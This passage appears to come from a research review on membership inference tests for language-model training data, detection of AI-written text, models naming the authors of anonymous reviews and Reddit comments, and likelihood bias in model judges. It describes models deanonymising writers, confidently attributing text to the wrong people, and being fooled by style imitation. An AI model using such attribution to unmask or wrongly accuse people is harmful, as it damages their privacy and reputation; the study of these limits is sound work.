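| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
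| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The loss test's AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.20 when Llama 3.1 wrote the unseen passages. In four out of five pairs, the test rated a passage GPT-Neo had never seen as more likely to be training data than one it had trained on. GPT-Neo was released three years before Llama 3.1, so it cannot have trained on Llama 3.1's output.

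Min-K% and Min-K%++ did even worse than the plain loss test, probably because they treat very unlikely tokens as a sign of unseen text. A model rarely picks such tokens when it writes, but human writing contains them even when the model has trained on it.

The reference test's results depended on the source of the text. Its AUC was only 0.06 against GPT-Neo's own output but 0.61 against GPT-3.5's, the same as against human writing. Text from an unrelated model is probably about equally predictable to GPT-Neo and to the reference model, so subtracting one loss from the other removes the effect of that predictability. GPT-Neo's own output is more predictable to GPT-Neo than to the reference model, and the test uses that difference as evidence of training.

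These results matter for researchers who use machine-written text as unseen examples because it is easy to make and cannot have been in an older model's training data. A membership test may fail on such text but work on human writing, or the reverse.

### The zlib exception

Only the zlib test kept an AUC above 0.5 against every writer in the table. On scientific papers, its AUC against Llama 2's output reached 0.996. Naseh and Mireshghallah suggest that adjusting for compression avoids some of the problems of likelihood, but leave the exact reason open.

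Koike and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Machine text tends to be more repetitive than human text, so it compresses better. Its loss and compressed size are both lower, so dividing one by the other cancels much of the difference between the two kinds of text. This fits their finding that zlib ranked 10th of 15 on membership but 14th on detection.

Cancellation alone would only move the AUC towards the value for human text, though, and zlib often raised it far above that value, probably because the correction was too strong. Suppose a training passage has a loss of 2.4 and compresses to 400 bytes, while a machine-written one has a loss of 1.5 and compresses to 200 bytes. Dividing loss by compressed size gives scores of 0.0060 and 0.0075. A lower score counts as evidence of training, so the test gets this pair right, but only because the machine-written passage compressed to fewer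 bytes. Shorter machine-written passages would have the same effect, because they also compress to fewer bytes.

If this is right, zlib's high AUCs are not evidence that it is good at finding training data. Only the unseen texts changed when its AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.96, so the increase must come from the difference between human and machine writing. The test was still partly detecting machine text, but now that error raised its score. It also detects machine text unreliably. On scientific abstracts, Koike and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.999 for text from one large Llama 2 model and 0.47 for text from MPT-30B.

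### How much does one exposure change?

Machine-written text can look more like training data than real training data does, because training on a text once usually changes a model very little. The best measurement of this is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), which used OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and their order.

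They repeated the model's mid-training stage of 50 billion tokens, replacing 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents. They had first sorted these documents into 7,814 pairs of similar type, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document of each pair to insert. The institute's original model served as a control, since it had seen the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

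The main results cover 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts that the model had not seen before. One exposure raised a document's average log-probability by 0.0221 per token compared with its partner, which lowers perplexity by about 2%. The difference between human and machine writing is often far greater. In the comparison of human and ChatGPT answers described earlier, the median perplexity of the ChatGPT answers was about a quarter of that of the human ones. This comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but a correction for predictability would have to be very accurate to reveal a 2% change.

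The trace grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and 32 copies were enough to halve a paper's perplexity. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a test could identify 6% of the inserted papers after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These percentages are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies. Further training weakens the trace. Documents from the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 updates had lost at least 79% of their initial effect by the end.

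Most of the tokens inserted in the experiment came from papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post their work. Other arXiv papers, which neither model had seen during the stage, also became more predictable, by 0.0421 per token. This is nearly twice the 0.0232 that an inserted arXiv paper gained over its partner. A researcher who compared the two models on an unseen paper could easily conclude that the second model had trained on that paper rather than on similar ones.

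### Membership tests on human writing

In early studies, researchers often took their training texts from before a model was built and their unseen texts from afterwards, and reported AUCs of about 0.8, according to *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). But old and new articles differ in subject and vocabulary. According to Banaei and colleagues, Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple classifiers with no access to the model could beat the best published tests on such benchmarks. In the same year, Duan and colleagues introduced MIMIR, a benchmark that draws both seen and unseen texts from the same collection, and found that most tests barely beat guessing.

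So either the tests were too crude or there was little to find. To investigate, Hayes and colleagues ran the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which needs much more compute. For each text, LiRA compares the target model's loss with the losses of many reference models, some trained on the text and some not. They trained over 4,000 models for this, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each attack.

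LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model that had seen its data once. Larger models were not consistently easier to test. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Repetition also mattered, as the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers trained a small model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it. They found no correlation between how easily a test could identify a text as training data and how easily they could extract it from the model, so testing and extraction seem to measure different aspects of memorisation.

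Tests that need less computation remain weak in 2026. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of them on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They matched the training texts and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date. They also discarded any supposedly unseen text if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences occurred in the full training data. A classifier given only the words in the texts did no better than guessing at telling the two groups apart, which suggests that the matching worked.

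The best average AUC was 0.68, reached by both zlib and a more complicated method that learns from labelled examples. The average for the 15 methods that need no labels was 0.58. When the researchers dropped the matching, individual AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the perplexity test's AUC rose by 0.29 while zlib's fell by 0.31. Scores on a poorly matched benchmark, whether high or low, are therefore weak evidence of how well a test works.

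Purpose-built collections of maths problems and solutions were much easier to identify than other text. The better methods had an average AUC of 0.86 on these collections, compared with 0.59 on everything else. Neither the topic nor the number of copies explains the difference. Ordinary web pages and forum posts about maths were no easier to identify than text on other subjects, and some texts in these collections had fewer copies than web pages that were harder to identify.

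Banaei and colleagues found something similar with short, formulaic posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With their original model as the reference, the AUC was 0.96 for these posts and 0.72 for arXiv papers, even though one exposure had a similar average effect on both. The papers' scores varied much more for other reasons, which made the effect harder to detect. The maths collections may resemble the Stack Exchange posts, because their rigid format leaves less room for variation.

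Even with an ideal reference model, most decisions about single documents are unreliable. Over all 4,832 pairs, Banaei and colleagues got an AUC of 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If somebody screened 100,000 documents, 200 of which were in the training data, the test would flag about eight of the 200, along with nearly 1,000 that were not in the training data. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of document raised the detection rate to 31.4%, but this requires comparable unseen documents of every type, and outsiders would not normally have the ideal reference model either.

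### Tests on whole collections

Publishers and authors often want to know whether a model trained on a whole collection of texts. This is easier to test than training on a single document because differences between documents average out. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, one exposure had an effect of 0.0221 with a standard deviation of 0.0309 across pairs, so for a single pair the effect is smaller than the noise. Averaging over 13 pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.0309/√13, or about 0.0086, and the effect is then 2.6 times the standard deviation. Thirteen pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the training at the usual 5% significance level. With a public earlier version of the model as the reference, which an outsider is more likely to have, the test needed 87 pairs.

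Averaging doesn't remove a consistent difference between the two groups of texts, so a larger collection would only make a wrong answer look more certain. When Banaei and colleagues compared forum posts with 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted into the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in over 99.9% of trials.

Good comparison texts are hard to find, even within one writer's work. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled 1,400 posts by a single blogger and trained a model on some of them. They then ran a standard test for whole datasets on posts they had left out of training, using other unused posts for comparison. The test gave the wrong result at every sample size they tried, indicating that the model had trained on the left-out posts it was checking. Differences in topic between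 posts were enough to cause this error.

Their solution was to have a model write the comparison texts, but membership tests confuse machine text with training data. To keep the machine text close to the author's, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on part of the author's writing and had it complete short passages from the rest, so that each real ending had a machine-written counterpart. They then trained two classifiers to tell the real endings from the machine-written ones. One used only the text, and the other also used membership scores from the model under suspicion. If adding the scores improves the classification, the improvement should come from the suspected model having been trained on the real texts, because both classifiers can already use the difference between human and machine writing.

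On the blog posts, the membership scores raised the AUC from 0.538 to 0.556 when the model had trained on the posts and from 0.538 to 0.539 when it had not. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The method also correctly identified both training data and unseen data from all 16 parts of the Pile that the researchers tried. Without the text-only classifier as a control, the test gave a positive result whether or not the model had trained on the text. However, for four of the unseen sets, the p-value was between 0.06 and 0.09, just above the 0.05 cut-off for a positive result. The method also needs a lot of text, with about 1,000 real passages for the final comparison alone.

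All of these tests require token probabilities, which many companies do not release. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, use only a model's written answers. They train two sets of models, one with the disputed dataset and one without, and check which set the suspect model resembles more. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) instead fine-tunes the suspect model and measures how far its output shifts, because the shift tends to be larger for data that were in the original training set.

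The order in which a model saw its training data could help distinguish machine-written text from memorised text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) shows that a language model retains detectable traces of this order. Models reuse phrases from training in new contexts, so the traces also appear in the text they write. A person who has never seen the training order has no reason to write text that reflects it, so a match could link a text to a particular model, which low perplexity cannot do. However, the test requires knowing the training order, and in most cases only the developer knows it.

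## Can a model name the author of a text it has never seen?

On 12 May 2026, the literary magazine *Granta* published the regional winners of that year's Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers soon accused the Caribbean winner, the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, of using AI to write his story, "The Serpent in the Grove". According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), Nazir insisted that the story was his own work.

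*Granta*, whose editors play no part in choosing the winners, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude whether the story was AI-generated. According to the magazine's publisher, Rausing (2026), Claude answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". The answer ended more cautiously, citing a few passages whose odd, specific detail pointed towards a human writer. Rausing added that AI criticism of the prize's authors might reflect AI bias.

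Kejera (2026) reports in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that the detector Pangram processed every winning story since 2012 and also found at least some AI use in Nazir's story and in stories by two other writers.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, instead examined the regional winners' drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines, and concluded that none of the winners had used AI, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). The foundation then named Nazir the overall winner from 7,806 entries. *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize.

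Drafts and timestamps are more direct evidence of authorship than the style of the finished story, and neither Claude nor Pangram had access to them. If the Foundation is right, both tools made the same mistake, so their agreement was weak evidence. Other literary prizes had similar disputes that year. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that all the accused authors were nonwhite, and describes one of them, the Caine Prize winner Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, as cleared.

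Desai and colleagues argue that the newest models can often work out who or what wrote a text, and that *Granta*, which many people mocked for asking a chatbot, was only a few months early. Their experiments from December 2026 are much better evidence for this than the Commonwealth case, in which the Foundation's finding contradicts Claude's answer.

The researchers gave each model a single text and asked whether a human or an AI wrote it, which company's model wrote it (for AI text), or which person wrote it (for human text). The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. The researchers ran nearly all the tests through programming interfaces instead of chat apps, because in an early run a coding tool had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. One of the twelve researchers works for Pangram, which some of the tests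 use both as a comparison and as a filter.

### Human or machine?

The first test used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including peer reviews, student essays, news and fiction. Desai and colleagues treated who wrote a text and whose ideas it contains as separate questions, since a person and a model can each write up the other's ideas.

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were right about the prose 94% to 95% of the time, averaged over the four combinations. Most of their errors were on human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, sometimes so lightly that only a few words changed. Excluding those texts, they scored 98% to 99%, about the same as Pangram's 98%. Of 9,687 English texts by humans, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one as AI prose and Pangram flagged none.

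The same three models were right about the source of the ideas 89% to 90% of the time, compared with 87% for IdeaLens, a detector trained for this purpose. They were least accurate when a person had put a model's ideas into their own words, scoring between 62% and 72%. Only 50 documents were of this kind, so those scores are rough.

The models may have trained on these public datasets, including the answers. To check, the researchers tested two of the models on 200 stories that appeared after their training cutoffs. Accuracy was at most 3.4 percentage points lower than on the fiction in the main test, so memorised answers can't explain much of the result.

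A second check used 1,000 news articles and opinion pieces from November 2026, published after all the tested models had been released. Nobody could verify who wrote them, so the researchers compared the models' answers with Pangram's. The leading models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of the articles. This high agreement is less convincing than it looks, because Pangram labelled 812 of the articles as human and a program that always answered "human" would have agreed on 81%. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon missed more than a fifth of the articles that Pangram labelled as AI.

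Models can also use what they have learned about dates. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it was written before language models existed. This reasoning fails when a model has rewritten an old document. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, Opus 5.5 was right about the prose 80% of the time overall, but only 35% of the time when it cited a date this way. The texts where it did so may have been harder anyway, because changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered no more of its verdicts than running the same prompt twice.

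The wording of the question can matter more. In a test on about 5,500 documents, GPT-6.1 Sol attributed human ideas to an AI 22.9% of the time when asked a bare question, much as *Granta* had asked Claude. With the full prompt, which defines the terms and requires evidence before a verdict, the rate was 2.2%. The model attributed human prose to an AI about 3% of the time with either prompt.

The models have also improved since the dispute. Claude Opus 4.7, released the month before it, was right about the prose of 84% of 860 sampled documents, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, about 92%. Rausing's statement doesn't specify which version of Claude *Granta* used.

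### Which company's model?

Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 AI labs write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Five models then tried to name the source of each text. The table shows how often they named the right lab and how often they named the exact model.

| Detector | Right lab: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts | Right lab: texts from the other eight labs | Exact model: all texts |
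|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The top three models nearly always recognised text from the three largest labs, and they were no better at recognising their own lab's writing. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, for example, recognised every text from OpenAI and Google and 99.3% of those from Anthropic.

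These percentages don't count the texts that Fable 5.2 wrongly attributed to a lab. It was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% of the time when it named OpenAI. It attributed most of the texts from xAI and MiniMax, and about half of those from Zhipu, to those two labs. If all we know is that Fable 5.2 attributed a text to Claude, we therefore can't be 98% sure that Claude wrote it. The 51% figure depends on the mix of texts, well over half of which came from eight smaller labs, and would be higher if a larger share came from Claude.

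Naming the exact model was much harder. *Know Thyself?* found in 2025 that models identified the exact source model at close to chance, and this is still roughly true for texts from recent models. Fable 5.2 named the correct model for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The top three detectors usually named an older model from the same lab.

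We would expect this if the answers depend on exposure. A detector can attach a style to the name "GPT-6 Astra" only if its training data included text linked to that name, and such text takes time to build up online. A lab's general style seems to carry over from one version to the next, so the lab is easier to name than the specific model. Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of texts by GPT-6.1 Sol as OpenAI's, although that model came out a week after Opus 5.5.

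### Why do detectors mistake Kimi for Claude?

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Chinese labs Moonshot and Zhipu. The detectors also attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to OpenAI.

Lack of exposure could explain this. If a detector's training data contained little text labelled as Kimi's, the detector might attribute Kimi's text to a better-known lab. Another possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's output and the new model picks up the existing one's style. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Zhipu and several other labs of distilling Claude, and Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

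Fable 5.2 named Moonshot as the lab behind 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, but none by K3. K3 came out in July 2026, just after Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff in June. Lack of exposure doesn't seem enough to explain the result, though, because Fable 5.2 also recognised the lab behind 97% of texts by Claude Opus 5.5 and all of those by GPT-6.1 Sol, which both came out in September. If K3 had kept the style of earlier Kimi models, Fable 5.2 should have recognised at least some of its texts.

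The detectors' explanations also suggest that Kimi's style changed between K2 and K3. Opus 5.5 attributed 88% of K2's texts and nearly all of K3's to Claude, but it found far more of Claude's usual traits in K3's writing, such as dry wit and endings that return to the opening. If it were only listing Claude-like features to justify its answer, it should have done so about equally for both models. Desai and colleagues found the same shift in a statistical analysis of style that didn't depend on the explanations.

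So lack of exposure probably accounts for most of the open-weight texts that detectors attribute to Claude, since the detectors cited few of Claude's distinctive traits in them. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, however, do seem to write more like Claude. This is consistent with deliberate distillation but doesn't prove it, because a lab that trains on recent web pages will also take in a lot of other labs' output. By one estimate the researchers cite, 31% of filtered web text from August 2026 was AI-generated. But ordinary web text seems unlikely to have changed Kimi's style so much in the three months between K2.6 and K3.

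### Which person?

There are far more possible human authors than chatbots, and most people have published much less than a chatbot. Fable 5.2 still named the right person for 55% of 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Opus 5.5 managed 49%, Gemini 4 Argon 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. The 3,342 reviewers wrote about 4.5 reviews each, so the share of reviewers a model can identify may differ from these shares of reviews.

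The models can't have memorised the answers, because neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities were ever public. One of the researchers had been a programme chair of the conference and had ethics approval to analyse the reviews. He ran these experiments alone and did not share the reviews with the others. Answers with small variations in names, such as an abbreviated first name, counted as correct. With exact matching, Fable 5.2 scored 50%.

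The team ran the same test on five other collections:

- 398 private reviews by six researchers, four of them authors of the study. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 56%.
- 1,559 signed reviews from journals. It named the writer of 78% of those from the *Nature* family, but did much worse on the rest.
- 120 new papers on language processing. It named at least one of the authors of 46%.
- 1,258 comments on the discussion site Reddit. It named the username behind 31%.
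- 206 short stories and excerpts from novels, where the result depended heavily on how well known the author was.

Apart from the private reviews, all these texts appeared after the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. That makes Opus 5.5 the most reliable test, since developers may add newer material late in training, after the official knowledge cutoff. Fable 5.2 has a June cutoff but came out about ten days after the team finished collecting texts, so it could have been trained on some of them. Opus 5.5 could not have been, and it still correctly named the writer for 17% of the Reddit comments and an author for 43% of the papers that Pangram did not label as AI-written.

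So a model can name the author of a text that was not in its training data. But the author's other writing may well have been in that data, and the controls don't remove it.

### Style or subject?

A model might identify an author by recognising their style or by knowing who works on the topic. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 recent papers. When they gave Opus 5.5 five keywords about a paper's topic and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem, one of the two was an author of the paper 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When Opus 5.5 had the full text and was asked to name the author, it was right 76% of the time.

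The full text therefore contains a lot of information beyond the topic, but this isn't necessarily style, because a paper also reveals its authors' methods, favourite examples and earlier work. In the journal reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own publications and 17% of those who did not. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so self-citation can't account for most of the correct answers.

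To separate style from content in another way, the researchers had Gemini 4 Argon paraphrase the texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning. On the private reviews, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon fell from about 41% to 15%. On Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's fell from 17% to 10%. On papers, accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%, probably because much of what identifies a paper's authors is its content. Paraphrasing would help anonymous reviewers most, but models could still identify some of them.

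Outside information makes identification even easier. When the researchers added the conference's public list of reviewers to the prompt, Fable 5.2's accuracy on a sample of 2,000 ICML reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%.

### How exposure shapes the answers

For every kind of writer the team examined, accuracy rose with some measure of how much of that writer a model had probably seen. The figures below are for Fable 5.2.

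| Writers | Least exposure | Middle | Most exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML reviewers, by the model's own familiarity rating | 0% (rated 0) | – | 76% (rated 3) |
| Reddit users, by posts and comments in that forum over the past year | 2% (none) | 13% (1–50) | 69% (over 500) |
| Fiction writers, by ratings on the book site Goodreads | 4% (no profile) | 50% (1,000–10,000) | 100% (over 10,000) |

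The familiarity ratings, which a model gives from a name alone, predicted correct identification better than the public measures did. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings distinguished the accounts it could identify from those it could not with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for post count. Among accounts that posted about equally often, it identified 17% to 56% of those it rated as familiar and at most 14% of the others.

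Accuracy also varied with the forum's subject. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++ but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that labs may choose more training data from programming forums to make their models better at coding.

None of this directly shows that exposure causes the successes. Well-known authors may also write more distinctively or at greater length, and longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. A self-rating also measures what the model can recall about a person, so we would expect it to predict recall in another task. A cleaner experiment would train two models that differ only in whether their data include a certain author's writing.

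Fine-tuning a model to identify authors can make an author's fame matter less. Desai and colleagues cite Hicke and Mimno's *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025), a study of how language models process literary style, as evidence that models can identify famous authors but struggle with less popular ones. However, *Looking for the Inner Music* found no effect of popularity after fine-tuning. This fits the exposure explanation quite well, because fine-tuning gives a model labelled samples of each author, so how much of their work it had already seen matters less.

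### Recalling names from a title

Zhong and colleagues studied a simpler task, in which they gave models a paper's title and year and asked who wrote it. The models had no text to analyse, so this only tests whether they can recall a fact. The study used 9,108 papers from eight disciplines, spread roughly evenly across citation levels, and three models that are now old: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

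Because most papers have several authors, they used a score that gives partial credit:

error = (invented + missed) / (correct + invented + missed)

If a paper has three authors and the model names two of them plus someone else, two names are correct, one is invented and one is missing, so the error is 2/4, or 50%. Average error was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. The pattern was the same for all three models and in all eight disciplines. Most papers are closer to the high-error end of that range. The median paper in the full collection of 1.92 million, from which the sample came, had seven citations.

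*Neo-Classic* found a similar gap in Chinese poetry, where the model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 84% on poems from the Tang dynasty but 34% on contemporary ones. People have reprinted the best-known Tang poems for centuries, so a high score on them may come from memorising the poems themselves, a problem the ICML reviews don't have.

Citations predicted much less in the test on ICML reviews, where their correlation with how often Fable 5.2 identified a reviewer was only 0.11. A better predictor was how often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a large public training corpus, with a correlation of 0.31. One possible reason is that citations usually repeat a paper's title and authors together, which is what a model needs to answer a question about who wrote it, but they don't add examples of how the author writes.

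A model can fail to name an author even when it has stored the information. In a multiple-choice version of the task, Zhong and colleagues found that most failures on obscure papers came from difficulty retrieving the names. Some correct choices may have been educated guesses, for instance if only one option fitted the paper's field. But the Reddit results also suggest that retrieval is a problem. When the researchers let Fable 5.2 reason for longer, its accuracy rose from 8% to 44% on accounts it rated as slightly familiar, but stayed at about 90% on very familiar ones. Only 19 accounts were rated slightly familiar, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

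A low score on a quick test doesn't prove that a writer is anonymous, because the same model may identify them if given more computing time.

### Wrong names

When a model fails to identify an obscure author, it may give no name, which protects the author's privacy, or name the wrong person, which could harm that person. In these experiments the models usually gave a name, partly because the prompt told them to give their best answer even when unsure. Fable 5.2 gave no name for only 6.9% of the documents.

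The models in the title test did the same. Zhong and colleagues also measured what share of the names in an answer were invented and what share of the real authors were missing. On average, these two rates differed by less than one percentage point, because the models replaced names they could not recall with other people's names. If they had left those names out, the share missing would have been much higher than the share invented.

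A model's stated confidence helps to filter out such guesses, at least for the best models. Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more in a quarter of its answers, and Desai and colleagues found that 87% of these were correct. Fable 5.2 was both wrong and at least 80% confident in only 0.3% of all its answers, compared with 0.4% for Opus 5.5, 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported the highest average confidence, although it was the least accurate of the five models on the ICML reviews.

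If the 0.3% rate held, a company that ran Fable 5.2 on 100,000 anonymous comments could expect it to confidently attribute about 300 of them to the wrong people.

Repeating the question also helps show which answers are likely to be right. The researchers ran Fable 5.2 five times on each Reddit comment. It gave the same answer every time for 32.6% of the comments. That answer was right for 25% of all comments and wrong for 7.6%, so when all five answers agreed, they were correct about 77% of the time.

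A model can only name people it recalls, so its wrong guesses probably fall mostly on people who are well known in the field, though these error rates don't show whose names come up by mistake. The results for labs show how large this effect can be. Nearly half of the texts that Fable 5.2 attributed to Anthropic came from other companies.

A model can be accurate on familiar authors and still attribute other people's writing to them. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of reviews by the reviewers it rated most familiar, but the share of its attributions to such people that are correct could be much lower. Suppose 100 reviews come from familiar reviewers and 900 from unfamiliar ones. The model correctly attributes 76 of the first group. If it also gives a familiar person's name to 10% of the second group, a figure made up for this example, that adds 90 false attributions, and fewer than half of the reviews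 it attributes to familiar people are really theirs. Somebody accused of writing an anonymous review would need to know the real false-attribution rate and how much it falls when the model reports high confidence.

Someone could deliberately cause a model to name the wrong author by imitating another writer's style. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, and had it write two comments in that user's style. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each comment. It named the imitated user from at least one comment for 45% of the 166 accounts that it rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor had identified. Opus 5.5 both wrote the imitations and attributed them, so another model might not make the same mistake. The test also doesn't show whether the imitations would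 convince a human reader.

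## Do model judges give higher marks to predictable text?

Researchers can count a model's mistakes about who wrote a text because there is a right answer. There is usually no right answer about how good a text is, so it is harder to tell whether a judge is rewarding quality or only predictability.

Even a fair judge would tend to give higher marks to essays with low perplexity, because spelling mistakes, garbled sentences and abrupt changes of subject raise perplexity and also make an essay worse. This tendency alone therefore doesn't prove that a judge favours predictable text for its own sake.

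Human readers also like predictable text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers, matched by prompt and by human rating for correctness. They modelled the human rating for overall helpfulness as the answer's true usefulness plus a weight times its log-likelihood under an open model. The estimated weight was 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean that predictability made no difference. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so some of this preference may be justified.

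*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) found a weaker link in people's ratings of 200 short stories. Ratings for almost every aspect of creativity fell slightly as perplexity rose. The strongest correlation, −0.23, was for how effective a story was.

A better test is therefore whether model judges favour predictable text more than people do. If people choose the more predictable of two answers 60% of the time and a judge chooses it 75% of the time, only the extra 15 percentage points suggest a bias in the judge. This test uses human opinion as the standard, so a judge that shares people's own bias towards predictable text could still pass.

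Three studies that first appeared in 2024 made this comparison, and most later claims about judges and perplexity go back to them.

### Likelihood bias

In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) define likelihood bias as a judge's tendency to overrate likely text and underrate unlikely text, compared with human ratings. They rescale the judge's scores and the human scores to the same mean and range, then subtract the human score from the judge's score for each text. They measure the bias as the rank correlation between this difference and the text's log-likelihood.

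Suppose a judge gives three sentences scores of 5, 4 and 3, and people give them 3, 4 and 5. The differences are +2, 0 and −2. If the sentences are also in order from most to least likely, the bias is 1, the maximum. A bias of 0 means that the judge's disagreements with people are uncorrelated with likelihood.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B as judges on two tasks. One was scoring English sentences that other systems had written from structured data, and the other was scoring corrections of ungrammatical sentences. Both judges showed a bias on both tasks, and GPT-3.5's was about twice as large.

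The bias also varied with the criterion. On the sentences written from data, it was largest for relevance, at 0.43 for GPT-3.5 and 0.28 for Llama 2, compared with 0.26 and 0.20 for fluency. Predictable wording is a better reason to give a sentence a high score for fluency, which depends on the sentence alone, than for relevance, which depends on how the sentence relates to the data.

To reduce the bias, Ohi and colleagues added eight examples with human scores to the judge's prompt. To choose them, they took each training example's log-likelihood and the difference between the judge's score and the human score, rescaled both to run from −1 to 1, and added them. They picked the eight examples with sums furthest from zero. A sentence with a rescaled likelihood of 0.8 that the judge overrated by 0.7 gets a sum of 1.5, so it is a good candidate. If the judge had underrated it by 0.7, the sum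 would be only 0.1. The "before" figures below come from prompts with eight randomly chosen examples. "Agreement" is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores.

| Task | Judge | Bias before | Bias after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from data | GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Sentences from data | Llama 2 13B | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
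| Grammar correction | GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Grammar correction | Llama 2 13B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The method nearly eliminated Llama 2's bias on the first task but left most of GPT-3.5's bias on both tasks. The reductions narrowly missed statistical significance on the first task and missed it by more on the second. The method also needs existing human scores, and its eight examples take up a lot of space in the prompt if the texts are long.

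The measure has two problems. OpenAI did not provide likelihoods for GPT-3.5, so the researchers used Llama 2's instead. The formula also uses the log-likelihood of the whole text without correcting for length. Longer texts have lower likelihoods, so a judge that marked them more harshly than people do would appear to have a likelihood bias even if it ignored predictability.

### GPT-4's marks for news summaries

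Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared how GPT-4 and human experts rated 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles. They grouped the summaries by rating and calculated each group's average perplexity, using an older OpenAI model because GPT-4's probabilities were not available. They did the same for the articles. The table shows the results for relevance, or how well a summary selects the important content.

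| Rating | Summary perplexity: GPT-4's ratings | Summary perplexity: experts' ratings | Article perplexity: GPT-4's ratings | Article perplexity: experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.42 | 7.53 | 8.51 | 7.94 |
| 2 | 7.53 | 7.14 | 7.79 | 7.53 |
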